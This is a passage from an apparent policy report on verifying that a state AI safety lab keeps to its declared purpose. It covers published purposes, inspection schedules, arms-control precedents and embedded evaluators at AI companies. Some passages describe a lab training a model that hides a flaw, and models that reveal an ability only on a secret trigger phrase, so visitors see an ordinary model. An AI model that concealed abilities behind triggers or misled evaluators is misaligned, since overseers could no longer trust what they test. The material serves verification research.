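Belfield would publish some information and give the rest only to trusted bodies, such as the developer's home government. For instance, a company might tell the public that its security was good enough and give its government the full details.

This arrangement doesn't suit a state lab, because the rival distrusts the lab's home government. Restricted information would have to go to a third party that both governments trust, and no such party exists yet for AI. The companies Belfield describes also worry that competitors will learn their costs and release dates, but this hardly matters to a state lab that sells nothing.

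| Information | Publish | Show only to a trusted third party | Keep secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | The month of the run | Exact start and finish | Nothing, once the run is over |
| Data | Amount, broad types, and types left out | List of sources | Any hazardous material |
| Results | Main findings, including failures | Full test results | Recipes for making a model dangerous |
| Security | The standard the lab claims to meet | Evidence that it meets it | Layout, guards and software defences |
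| Outside testers | Their names and how many weeks they have | Their full reports | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed |

Officials can abuse secrecy to hide embarrassment or worse, so whenever the lab withholds a result, it should publish a notice giving the broad reason and a date for reconsidering the decision. A rival could accept one such notice for every twenty results, but not ten for every twenty.

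The lab can also keep its plan for a run secret and prove later that it wrote the plan beforehand. Before the run, it would publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the document. When the lab releases the plan some years later, readers can check that it matches the fingerprint. The lab must publish exactly one fingerprint per run, because otherwise it could prepare several plans and reveal whichever looked best.

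### How hard the promise is to take back

A minister can withdraw a policy statement in an afternoon. President Biden's order on reporting large training runs lasted less than 15 months.

A published budget is somewhat harder to reverse, because legislatures usually vote money a year at a time and auditors later report how officials spent it. Readers of the accounts would notice a new building or two hundred extra staff. But the lab already owns its chips, and switching them from safety research to weapons research would barely change the accounts.

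A purpose fixed in law is the hardest of the three to reverse. The legislature would have to vote on any change, normally in public and over several months, which is longer than the lab needs to reach its compute limit. The law could also set penalties for officials who ignored it. A rival would be less reassured if the government controlled its own legislature and courts. A treaty can bind a government more tightly than its own law. For example, the founding convention of CERN, the European physics laboratory, bans military work.

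The wording of a law matters as much as its rank. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans equipment "designed" to spread germs or toxins for hostile purposes. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark points out that "designed" describes the object, not its owner's intentions. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if its owner means to stir paint with it. The corresponding American law is looser because it exempts delivery systems that have a peaceful purpose. American officials built and tested a germ bomblet for defensive research in the late 1990s, and Enemark thinks this exemption may have led them to believe that doing so was lawful.

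The lab's government should follow the convention's wording rather than the American law's. Under a ban on "hostile use", rivals would have to rely on the government's own account of its intentions. A rule that no copy of the weights may leave the building, or that no defence ministry employee may use a model, forbids an act that a witness could report.

### What outsiders can check

The purpose is an intention, so evidence can contradict it but never prove it. If soldiers collect the model's weights, the government has lied or changed its mind. But five years without that happening wouldn't prove the government sincere, because it may not have needed the weights yet.

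Finding a contradiction should change a rival's estimate more than finding none. In a made-up example, outsiders would find a contradiction in any given year at 40% of hostile labs and, because of honest confusion, at 5% of peaceful ones. A rival that initially saw a 50% chance that the lab was hostile should raise that estimate to 89% after a contradiction, but lower it only to 39% after a year without one. A second clean year would lower it by less, because hostile labs that pass once tend to be good at hiding things.

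| Evidence | Fits a safety lab | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | A civilian ministry pays, and publishes the accounts | Defence or intelligence money, or spending that doesn't match the declared compute |
| Staff | Researchers who keep publishing and move on to universities | Weapons specialists, or researchers who fall silent after joining |
| Customers | Regulators, universities and other safety researchers | Military commands, or firms that do classified work with the models |
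| Evaluations | Tests of whether models deceive people or resist correction | Tests of attack skills, with no work on defences |
| Papers | Results from each declared run, including failures | Large runs that lead to nothing in print |

Comparing the lab's compute with its published results may be the best of these checks. If the lab reports 2 × 10^26 operations in a year and its publications account for 5 × 10^25, three-quarters of the compute is unexplained. Every lab has failed experiments and unfinished papers, so one such year would prove little, but a rival should worry if the unexplained share kept growing.

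A hostile government could fake most of this evidence for a while by hiring fifty real safety researchers and letting them publish real papers while their colleagues worked on something else. The cover would use up staff and compute, and the fifty researchers might notice what their colleagues were doing.

Safety research can also look hostile when it isn't. Enemark describes an American biodefence centre whose deputy director summarised its tasks in 2004 as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", the same list a weapons programme would have. The centre's stated aim was to understand threats well enough to defend against them, just as the invented lab trains deceptive models to learn how to correct them. Enemark also noticed a double standard in how the US State Department treated Chinese papers on how germs survive in the air as possible evidence of a weapons programme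 while American laboratories planned similar studies.

### Apertus and the Genesis Mission

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. They published its weights, training code and methods, along with what others would need to rebuild the training data. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the developers' own figure. The invented lab could perform that many operations in under four days.

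A foreign government could search the Apertus data for military material, run the model to see what it can do, and compare saved versions from different stages of training. It could not learn what else the centre's supercomputer was running in those months, or whether a Swiss ministry had privately trained a copy for another job. The stated purpose also does not restrict anyone else, since any army can download the model.

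The Swiss gave up little by being this open, because Apertus was well behind the best commercial models and its developers built it to give away. The invented lab could document its ordinary models in the same way, but it could not safely release the weights of a model it had deliberately made dangerous.

America's Genesis Mission would leave a foreign reader much less certain. The Department of Energy, which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, runs it under an executive order of November 2025. According to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026), seven of the 26 challenges the department has released focus on nuclear weapons and national security. Some are protective, such as tracing the origin of radioactive material after an attack, but another is meant to help warhead designers and producers work together faster.

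Genesis also includes open work. The Department of Energy (2026) has announced Genesis-Science-1, a research model with downloadable weights, and named Arcee AI as the company helping to develop it. Outsiders who offer data must pass five stages of review, on matters such as scientific fit and rights to the material. As the department describes them, none of these stages deals with military use.

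The civilian and defense sides share a good deal. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes one team that supplies models to both civilian science and the agency in charge of the warheads, with one repository from which both can reuse them. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reports that another supplier, Reflection AI, will use the department's computers and also has an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work.

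The US government says openly that it wants AI for both science and weapons, but a foreign reader could not tell whether a particular model or block of computer time served fusion research or warheads. The reader would be wrong to conclude that the science is a cover, since the department's laboratories have done both kinds of work for decades. This openness has some value, because nobody can expose nuclear work that the department already advertises. But a government that wanted to reassure rivals about a safety lab should not let the lab share a team or a model repository with its weapons programme.

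### Forty years of biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but permits research on defences against them, and it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and the first exchange took place in 1987.

The United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* cover most of what a rival would want to know about an AI lab. A state declares whether it has a biological defence programme and, if so, gives the programme's aims, its funding and the share of the money that goes to contractors. For each main facility, it states the location, the laboratory space at each containment level, the numbers of military and civilian staff, and their scientific disciplines. It also states whether the defence ministry funds the facility, describes the publication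 policy, and lists the past year's papers. The invented lab's government could reuse most of these questions, with chips in place of laboratory space.

Many states have never filled in the forms properly, or at all. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, notes that no more than half of the members submitted a return in any year before 2021. Participation has since improved. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) counts 108 returns by 12 September 2025, from a membership of 189. The record at that point was 113, set in 2024. In August 2025 the unit's chief said that 35 members had never submitted a return, down from 62 in 2020, according to *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a United Nations transcript.

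Few people read the returns that do arrive. In 2025, about 65% were open only to other member governments. When the unit polled about 60 of the national officials who handle the forms, 7% regularly read other countries' returns and 29% never did. The unit had a staff of four and no mandate to analyse the returns.

Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, many of whom worried about errors and omissions in states' returns. Some suspected certain states of deliberately concealing information. Other errors are honest and arise, for example, because governments disagree about what counts as biodefence. Nobody has the job of checking returns or asking about omissions. The forms also ask for details mainly about laboratories with the highest level of containment, although much dangerous work can happen at lower levels. An AI lab that reported only its largest training runs would leave a similar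 gap.

The Soviet case shows that a state can file false returns with few consequences. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, describes a secret programme of 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Russia told the 2025 meeting that it had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987, so Moscow filed returns for the first few years while running this programme. Most of what outsiders know about it came from scientists who defected or spoke out later. A rival that remembers Biopreparat will give little weight to an AI lab's civilian status alone.

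A government that leaves work out of its declarations can be accused of breaking the rules even if its purposes are honest. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret projects that the United States had not declared under the Biological Weapons Convention. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Defense Department had assembled a small production plant from commercial parts, which made only harmless substitutes for anthrax. The department also planned to reproduce a Russian anthrax strain that might defeat vaccines. Officials said that all three projects were defensive and lawful, but a former general counsel of the US arms control agency called that reading of the convention a "gross misrepresentation".

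*International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reported that foreign governments said little in public. But one European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefence. Only weeks before, the United States had rejected a proposed enforcement protocol for the convention, partly because it thought the protocol would make biodefence harder. The government would have had less to explain if it had declared even the general aim of each project.

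Members have barely changed the forms since 1991. At the 2025 meeting they discussed reviewing the forms every five years and having the support unit summarise the submissions. Russia wanted a new form for military biological work abroad. Several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed considered this proposal politically motivated. That December, the annual meeting failed to agree even on its own programme of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

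Talks went better in 2026, and by the end of the August session negotiators had provisionally agreed the whole section on the annual declarations, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That agreement binds nobody unless they also settle the rest of the package, which any one state can block. Their final session is due to open on 7 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 would then have to act on the result.

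Shearer and colleagues judge that the declarations have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in the convention. States can ignore the forms, and a false answer has no consequence unless somebody exposes it. These weaknesses explain the failure more than the questions on the forms do. Filling in the forms has still helped some governments find out what their own laboratories do. The invented lab's government should not neglect this benefit, because a rival may mistake an honest error for a lie.

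### The five questions

A hostile lab could easily write a convincing statement of purpose. Having to publish real findings from every declared run would be a greater burden, because research done as cover would take chips and people away from its real work. A law against military use would burden it even more, provided the courts were independent.

Anyone can read a published statement and check whether its figures are consistent with one another, though nobody can check the intention behind it. A rival's intelligence service can also compare the statement with information the lab doesn't know the service has, which makes lying riskier.

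Publishing the purpose of its training would reveal the lab's research agenda, its busiest months and which faults in AI models worry it most. That is more than declaring a compute limit would reveal, but much less than handing over code would. Rivals would also get useful safety research, which an honest government should be glad to share.

A breach could stay hidden for years. The American bomblet project began in 1997 and became public in 2001, and the Soviet programme lasted far longer. The lab needs only 58 days to train a model at its declared limit, so a rival that relied on published purposes alone would probably discover a breach too late.

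Publication can also end without anyone noticing, as reports arrive late and answers become vaguer. Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention are due on 15 April, but only 67 states met the deadline in 2025, so a late return is too common to be a warning sign. If the lab always published on fixed dates, its rivals would have reason to ask questions the first time it missed one.

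## Admitting foreign observers

A foreign scientist visiting the lab could ask its researchers why an experiment needed such a large model and judge whether the answers make sense, which someone who only reads the lab's published plans could not do. But the visitor's government might want to steal the lab's models or wreck its computers, so the host would have to decide whom to let in, for how long, what to show them and what they may report.

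### Whose observers, and for how long

A rival will trust its own experts most, but the host has to assume that at least one of them works for an intelligence service. Scientists from neutral countries pose less of a security risk, but the rival's analysts would have to rely on outsiders' reports. Observers from the host's allies would hardly help, since Beijing would treat a British report on an American lab as if it came from the United States. An international inspectorate would suit both sides best, but none exists for AI.

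One workable compromise is a team of six scientists from neutral countries and two of the rival's own officials. The rival names 20 scientists, the host strikes out up to ten, and six of the rest make the visit. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar for missile inspections, where each side submitted a list of inspectors and the other could object to individuals. Most of the team should have experience training large models, because a diplomat would learn little from looking around a data centre.

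A single visit can settle questions about things the host cannot change quickly, such as whether the building has room for 50,000 chips or 200,000. Observers have to return to check anything else, and under the limit of 10^26 operations, their visits can be no more than 44 days apart.

Fixed dates would let the lab tidy up before each visit, but completely random dates could leave long gaps. If observers had a one-in-thirty chance of arriving on any given day, the lab would have a 14% chance of going 58 days without a visit, long enough for a full run. Drawing a date by lot from the first 12 days of each month would be better, because no gap would exceed 42 days and the lab would never know the exact day in advance. The lab would still know that nobody was coming for the last 19 days of a 31-day month, in which it could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. The observers must therefore be able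 to ask about any hour since their last visit.

Observers could also live at the site. From 1988 to 2001, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet (later Russian) missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked because a missile is hard to smuggle out. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so observers at the lab's gate could monitor chip deliveries but wouldn't see someone take a model out.

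Observers living inside the building would learn more, including which teams work late and who visits them. They would also have months to befriend a staff member with access to the model weights. The hypothetical lab could reasonably let two observers live near the loading bay, where they would see every chip delivery, and admit the full team only for its monthly visit.

### A three-day visit under managed access

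Managed access means inspection under agreed restrictions, so that visitors can check the point at issue without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for it. When a member demands a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, the host may cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers and let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The host must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rules would work between hostile states.

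The visits will go better if the observers come to test specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that AI developers state what they believe about their models' safety and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify each statement. The plan below applies this approach to the invented lab. In it, Run 12 is the lab's experiment with a model that hides a flaw.

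| Time | What the observers do | Claim they test | What the host may keep covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1, morning | Read the serial numbers of 60 chips drawn by lot from the register, and the meter on the power supply | The building holds the declared 50,000 chips | Cable routes, alarms and guard posts |
| Day 1, afternoon | Name 30 chips and hours at random and ask what each chip was doing | All large runs appear in the published plans | Code and training settings |
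| Day 2, morning | Interview 12 staff drawn by lot, with no managers present | Nobody works for the armed forces | Unpublished methods, which staff may decline to discuss |
| Day 2, afternoon | Watch staff repeat a test from Run 12, with some questions of the observers' own | The model behaves as the lab's paper describes | The weights, and recipes for making a model dangerous |
| Day 3, morning | Enter any three rooms at an hour's notice | The site has no undeclared computers | Papers and screens |
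| Day 3, afternoon | Write and sign the report | | Facts on an agreed list of secrets |

The random questions on the first afternoon would do the most to check the lab's work. The lab's chips provide 36 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a secret run of 10^25 operations would use about 19% of them. Each randomly chosen chip-hour therefore has about a 19% chance of belonging to the secret run. Even if the observers recognized a false description of a job only half the time, they would catch the run about 95% of the time by checking 30 randomly chosen chip-hours. Two pairs of observers who spent 20 minutes on each one could finish in five hours.

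This works much less well for small runs. One of 10^24 operations would escape about three times in four.

Observers would also need to interview staff over several visits. If 20 of the lab's 400 staff knew of a secret project, 12 interviews would have a 46% chance of including at least one of them, and six monthly visits with 12 interviews each would have about a 98% chance. The interviewer would still have to notice that the person was lying. Staff should be free to decline questions about methods, but the observers should count the refusals. If refusals rose from two per visit to nine, the rival would want to know why.

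The host should be able to cut facts, but not conclusions, from the observers' report. For each cut, the observers could name the claim it affects and say whether they still stand by their finding. An umpire from a third country would read the uncut report and settle disputes, and both governments would receive the result on the same day.

The two officials from the rival will tell their own government everything they remember, including material cut from the written report, so the host can protect a secret only by not showing it to them.

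### What an expert in the room could and could not establish

The observers could be fairly sure of the number of chips and the rough size of the largest runs. They could also judge whether the researchers are what they claim to be by spending an afternoon discussing failed experiments and abandoned ideas with them. A weapons specialist with a week's coaching probably couldn't sustain that conversation the way someone who has spent two years studying deceptive models can.

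Even an expert could tell very little about what a model was learning by watching a training run on a screen. The run appears as a falling line, which would look much the same if part of the data taught the model to attack power grids. Run 12 used 10 trillion tokens of text and code. If one document in 10,000 contained hazardous material, a random sample of 1,000 documents would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Software can search much faster than people can, but the lab would have to let the observers run it on data the lab may want to protect.

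A demonstration of the finished model can mislead as well. Developers can train a model to reveal an ability only when the user types a secret phrase, and visitors who don't know the phrase would see an ordinary model. The host might also show a different model from the one it trained. To guard against this, the lab could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights at the end of each training run. Observers could compare it with the fingerprint of the model they are shown, but they would need a computer that both sides trust to calculate the second fingerprint.

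Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. These risks can also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For the same reasons, a foreign observer would learn less from two hours with the finished model than from records of who had used it since training.

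Observers would not see copies of the weights or anything the staff did on computers elsewhere. They can therefore help with doubts about size and, to some extent, purpose, but hardly at all with doubts about who will control the model.

### American instruments at the Soviet test site

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, and argued that nobody could verify a complete ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set out to prove the administration wrong. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three earthquake-monitoring stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project would also improve estimates of the size of past and future tests. The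 Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* reported that Americans would staff the Soviet stations and Soviet scientists would staff those near the Nevada site.

The rock under a test site affects how large a distant explosion seems. The hard, cold rock under the Soviet site carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, which absorbs more of their energy. An analyst who assumed the two were alike would overestimate the size of Soviet explosions. Instruments near the site could measure the difference. In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region, partly to see how sensitive the monitoring stations were.

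After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests, so they could study the rock but could not record the explosions.

In their Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with helping to show that the allegations of breaches were mistaken and with getting stalled talks moving. That probably overstates its role, because the CIA had already lowered its estimates of Soviet tests early in 1986. The project did more to show that Moscow would let foreigners with instruments stay near a site it had kept closed for decades.

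The two governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet specialists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American specialists measured a Soviet one on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In 1990 the governments agreed on rules for such measurements and ratified the treaty they had signed in 1974, which set the 150-kiloton limit.

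The 1988 experiment is the most encouraging precedent for the hypothetical lab. Each government sent its own specialists with equipment it trusted, and they measured a real test. The lab could similarly invite the rival to bring its own power meter and measure one declared training run from start to finish. As in 1988, a successful trial would show that the method worked but would not prove that the host had never cheated.

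### The laser at Sary Shagan

For years the Pentagon had warned that lasers at Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test site in Soviet Kazakhstan, could damage American satellites. On 7 and 8 July 1989, NRDC and the Soviet Academy took ten Americans, including scientists and members of Congress, to see the lasers and a nuclear materials complex in the Urals. The visitors took photographs, made a videotape and questioned the resident scientists.

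The visitors concluded that the laser would have to be about 1,000 times more powerful to harm a satellite. One of them called the main computer a "museum piece". The Pentagon watched the videotape and announced "no change in our estimate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, said the visitors had seen a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger military capability.

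Gaffney had a point about the rest of the Soviet Union, but it was a weak defence of the Pentagon's claim, which was about this site. The visitors had looked for the power supply and cooling that a satellite-killing laser needs, and said that neither was there. Three of them, Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), based their published notes partly on Soviet briefings, but briefings could not easily have hidden a cooling system from them. The Pentagon also had a stake in the answer, because it was asking Congress for $94.5 million for similar American weapons that year and citing the Soviet threat as the reason.

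Visitors can also judge a site too leniently. In September 1987, American members of Congress toured an unfinished Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that their government called a breach of the treaty limiting missile defences. They concluded that it did not yet break the treaty, but two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it did.

A private delegation is therefore unlikely to change a rival government's official estimate. Before any visit, the invented lab should ask the rival's analysts what they would expect to find if the lab were hostile. If they name something observers can look for, as the Pentagon might have named cooling equipment, they will find it harder to dismiss what the observers report.

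The visit helped make others possible. In December 1989 a Soviet delegation of ten scientists and negotiators toured an American laser laboratory near San Clemente, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989) reported that the US government hoped the tour would advance a proposal for regular laboratory visits under a missile defence treaty. The two governments never concluded that treaty.

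### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment in secret, and each told the other before announcing it publicly, Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Neither had opened all its nuclear plants to the IAEA. In July 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited Brazil's president, José Sarney, to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney received Alfonsín at Brazil's Aramar plant in April 1988. Experts from the two countries also visited each other's plants and met regularly.

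In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A further agreement that year brought in the IAEA, so that other countries didn't have to rely solely on the two neighbours' inspections of each other.

No other nuclear precedent has lasted so well, but the conditions were unusually good. Both countries had recently replaced military rule with civilian governments, they had settled their main quarrel over shared rivers in 1979, and neither seems to have thought the other was close to a bomb. The visits probably strengthened a trust that was already growing, whereas an American and a Chinese lab would start with much less trust.

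Brazil admitted nuclear inspectors without revealing all its secrets. In 2004 it refused to let the IAEA fully see its centrifuges at Resende, which stood behind panels, because it said the design was commercially valuable. The two sides agreed on a partial view, with checks on the uranium going in and out. An AI lab can also cover its machines, but an inspector can learn much less from the electricity going in and the results coming out than from uranium.

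### The American offer in Nevada

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but it still conducts subcritical experiments in tunnels in Nevada. These use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A very small nuclear explosion might look the same from outside.

In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, said the United States was open to an arrangement in which countries would check one another's experiments by observing them with radiation detectors. The United States had carried out 33 subcritical experiments by then and planned about three a year by the end of the decade (Hruby, 2023, *Remarks by NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby*).

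The detectors would have shown whether a chain reaction had taken place but could have revealed little about weapon design. Yet neither Russia nor China is known to have accepted by the end of 2026. The NNSA took foreign arms-control experts to the underground laboratory where it conducts the experiments, and in July 2024 it brought foreign diplomats to another tunnel (NNSA, 2024). But visitors to an empty tunnel cannot tell what happened there during an experiment.

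The host soon became less open. In late 2025 President Trump called for new nuclear testing, though his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports that officials had planned a subcritical experiment for April 2025, and that the NNSA's acting head did not comment when asked whether it had taken place.

Washington had made its offer conditional on reciprocity, which is natural in arms control but let its rivals block the offer by doing nothing. The hypothetical lab's government could host the first two visits without asking for anything in return, and require access to the rival's lab only for later ones.

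### Visits to biological sites

A fermenter can produce vaccine or anthrax, just as a chip can train a chatbot or a cyberweapon. Past visits to biological laboratories, which went badly, are therefore a closer parallel to visiting an AI lab than most nuclear visits are.

In January 1991, American and British experts toured four sites of Biopreparat, the civilian cover for Soviet germ-weapons work. Their hosts hid a great deal, and the visitors learned more from one unplanned conversation than from the official tour. At Vector, a research institute in Siberia, a staff member told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox, and more senior staff hastily denied it.

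A Soviet team visited American sites that December. Ken Alibek, then a senior Biopreparat official, recalled going home convinced that the United States had no offensive programme, but said the official Soviet report asserted the opposite. He defected the next year. His account suggests that an honest visit can persuade the visitors without changing what their government says.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia went further and agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with samples, interviews and recordings, and later to military sites. American and British teams visited Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. The Russians then visited sites in the United States and Britain, among them a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make germ weapons. Russian officials cited the plant as evidence that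 America had kept the ability to make such weapons.

The three governments could not agree on rules for the military sites, and the talks petered out by the mid-1990s. Russia's main military biological laboratories stayed closed. The visits had increased suspicion on both sides, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as an innocent explanation, so those who already expected a weapons programme took a large fermenter as evidence of one.

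The governments had also left the hardest sites until last. If the invented lab's government intends to admit observers to its military computing centres, it should settle the terms before the first visit to the lab. If it doesn't intend to admit them, it should say so at the start, so that a later refusal doesn't look like a broken promise.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

No government is known to have let a rival's observers into a frontier AI lab. The closest practice is a few months old and involves private companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving evaluators from the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of compute and training,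 is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the unpublished information on the public's behalf.

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups a month later. Two published their terms in some detail: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table's description of METR's terms at Anthropic comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

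| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company may cut | Material in preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; the report cannot cover models used only inside OpenAI |

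*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo Research's team may publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team may say so. A rival's observers should resist that rule, because the remark about smallpox at Vector would have failed both tests at first. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

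METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such access works in practice. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts and describe in general terms what was missing.

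Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. This would trouble a rival more than the cuts, because a rival would ask almost the same thing about a safety lab. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR was free to mention it, which is a good reason to give foreign observers the same freedom.

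These terms are better than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the company made no cuts.

Critics doubt that any such arrangement can restrain a company. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic wishes. Cotra's (2026) more basic worry, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict therefore rests largely on judgement, which outsiders cannot assess without the evidence behind it.

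### Why a domestic evaluator cannot stand in for a rival's

A committee of the British parliament has already sought the evidence behind METR's conclusions, asking Anthropic about the cuts on 27 November 2026. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company refused to supply the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The Chinese government certainly won't see evidence that was withheld from a friendly country's legislature.

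Anthropic can give METR so much access partly because METR's staff want to be invited back and American courts can enforce a promise of confidentiality. Neither would restrain a foreign intelligence officer. A company or government lab could not offer a rival the same access without revealing its methods, and American export law can treat even showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor as an export.

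The rival also has different questions from METR, which wants to know whether a company's models are dangerous and how fast they are improving. The rival wants to know whether the lab has kept to its limit and whether soldiers use its models, and an evaluator could answer METR's questions perfectly without looking into either. Beijing would also assume, rightly or wrongly, that Washington could pressure an American nonprofit.

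Domestic evaluators could still rehearse the visit plan. METR's staff could spend three days in the invented lab under the restrictions meant for foreigners, then compare their findings with what employee-like access revealed. The comparison would show the government how much the restrictions hide. The government could publish it and let the rival decide how much of it to believe.

### The five questions

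A hostile lab would have to move its forbidden work elsewhere or disguise it every month, and coach its staff to lie about it. This would be a real burden if the lab needed the declared chips, but a small one if it had a second site. An honest lab would lose a few days of work a month and accept a higher risk of spying, which in some countries may be reason enough to refuse observers.

Foreign observers let a rival state check the lab's claims for itself, which the measures discussed so far mostly do not. Observers can check the chips well and the largest training runs fairly well. They can check the lab's purpose only by talking to staff and looking for contradictions, and they can hardly check where the model weights are kept.

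Even under managed access, visitors learn the staff's faces and habits, the layout of the building and how good the researchers are. This is more than published plans reveal, and it is harder to limit because the host cannot predict what a clever visitor will notice.

Monthly visits could expose a run heading for 10^26 operations before it got there. A run of 10^25 would usually finish before the observers arrived, though they would probably find it afterwards. They might never discover that someone had copied a model.

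The rival would know at once if the host stopped the visits altogether, so a host that wanted to end them quietly would delay visas, close more rooms and offer lower-ranking staff for interview. The observers should publish the same few figures after each visit, such as days of delay, rooms refused and questions declined, so that the rival can see a slow withdrawal of access.

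## Sharing the lab with allies, neutrals or the rival

Of the four measures, sharing the lab is the one aimed mainly at doubts about control. Observers leave after three days, and a government that wants to give its armed forces a copy of a model can wait until they have gone. Partners who help run the lab are there all the time, and they may own some of its chips or hold part of the key to its model weights. Sharing should be judged by whether partners could block a diversion to military use, or at least expose it.

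Exposing what a host does is usually easier to arrange than blocking it, because exposure requires only a witness who knows what happened and is free to speak. To block the host, its partners need a vote that it respects or a machine that it can't bypass.

### Four ways to share the lab

| | National lab with foreign staff | Lab run with allies | Lab on neutral ground | Lab that includes the rival |
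| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the chips | The host | The host, or each ally for those on its soil | An international organisation | The members jointly |
| Who holds the weights | The host | The host, unless the allies split the key | The organisation | No member alone |
| Who can stop a run | The host | The host, and allies if they have a switch | The organisation's council | The council, or any member with a veto |
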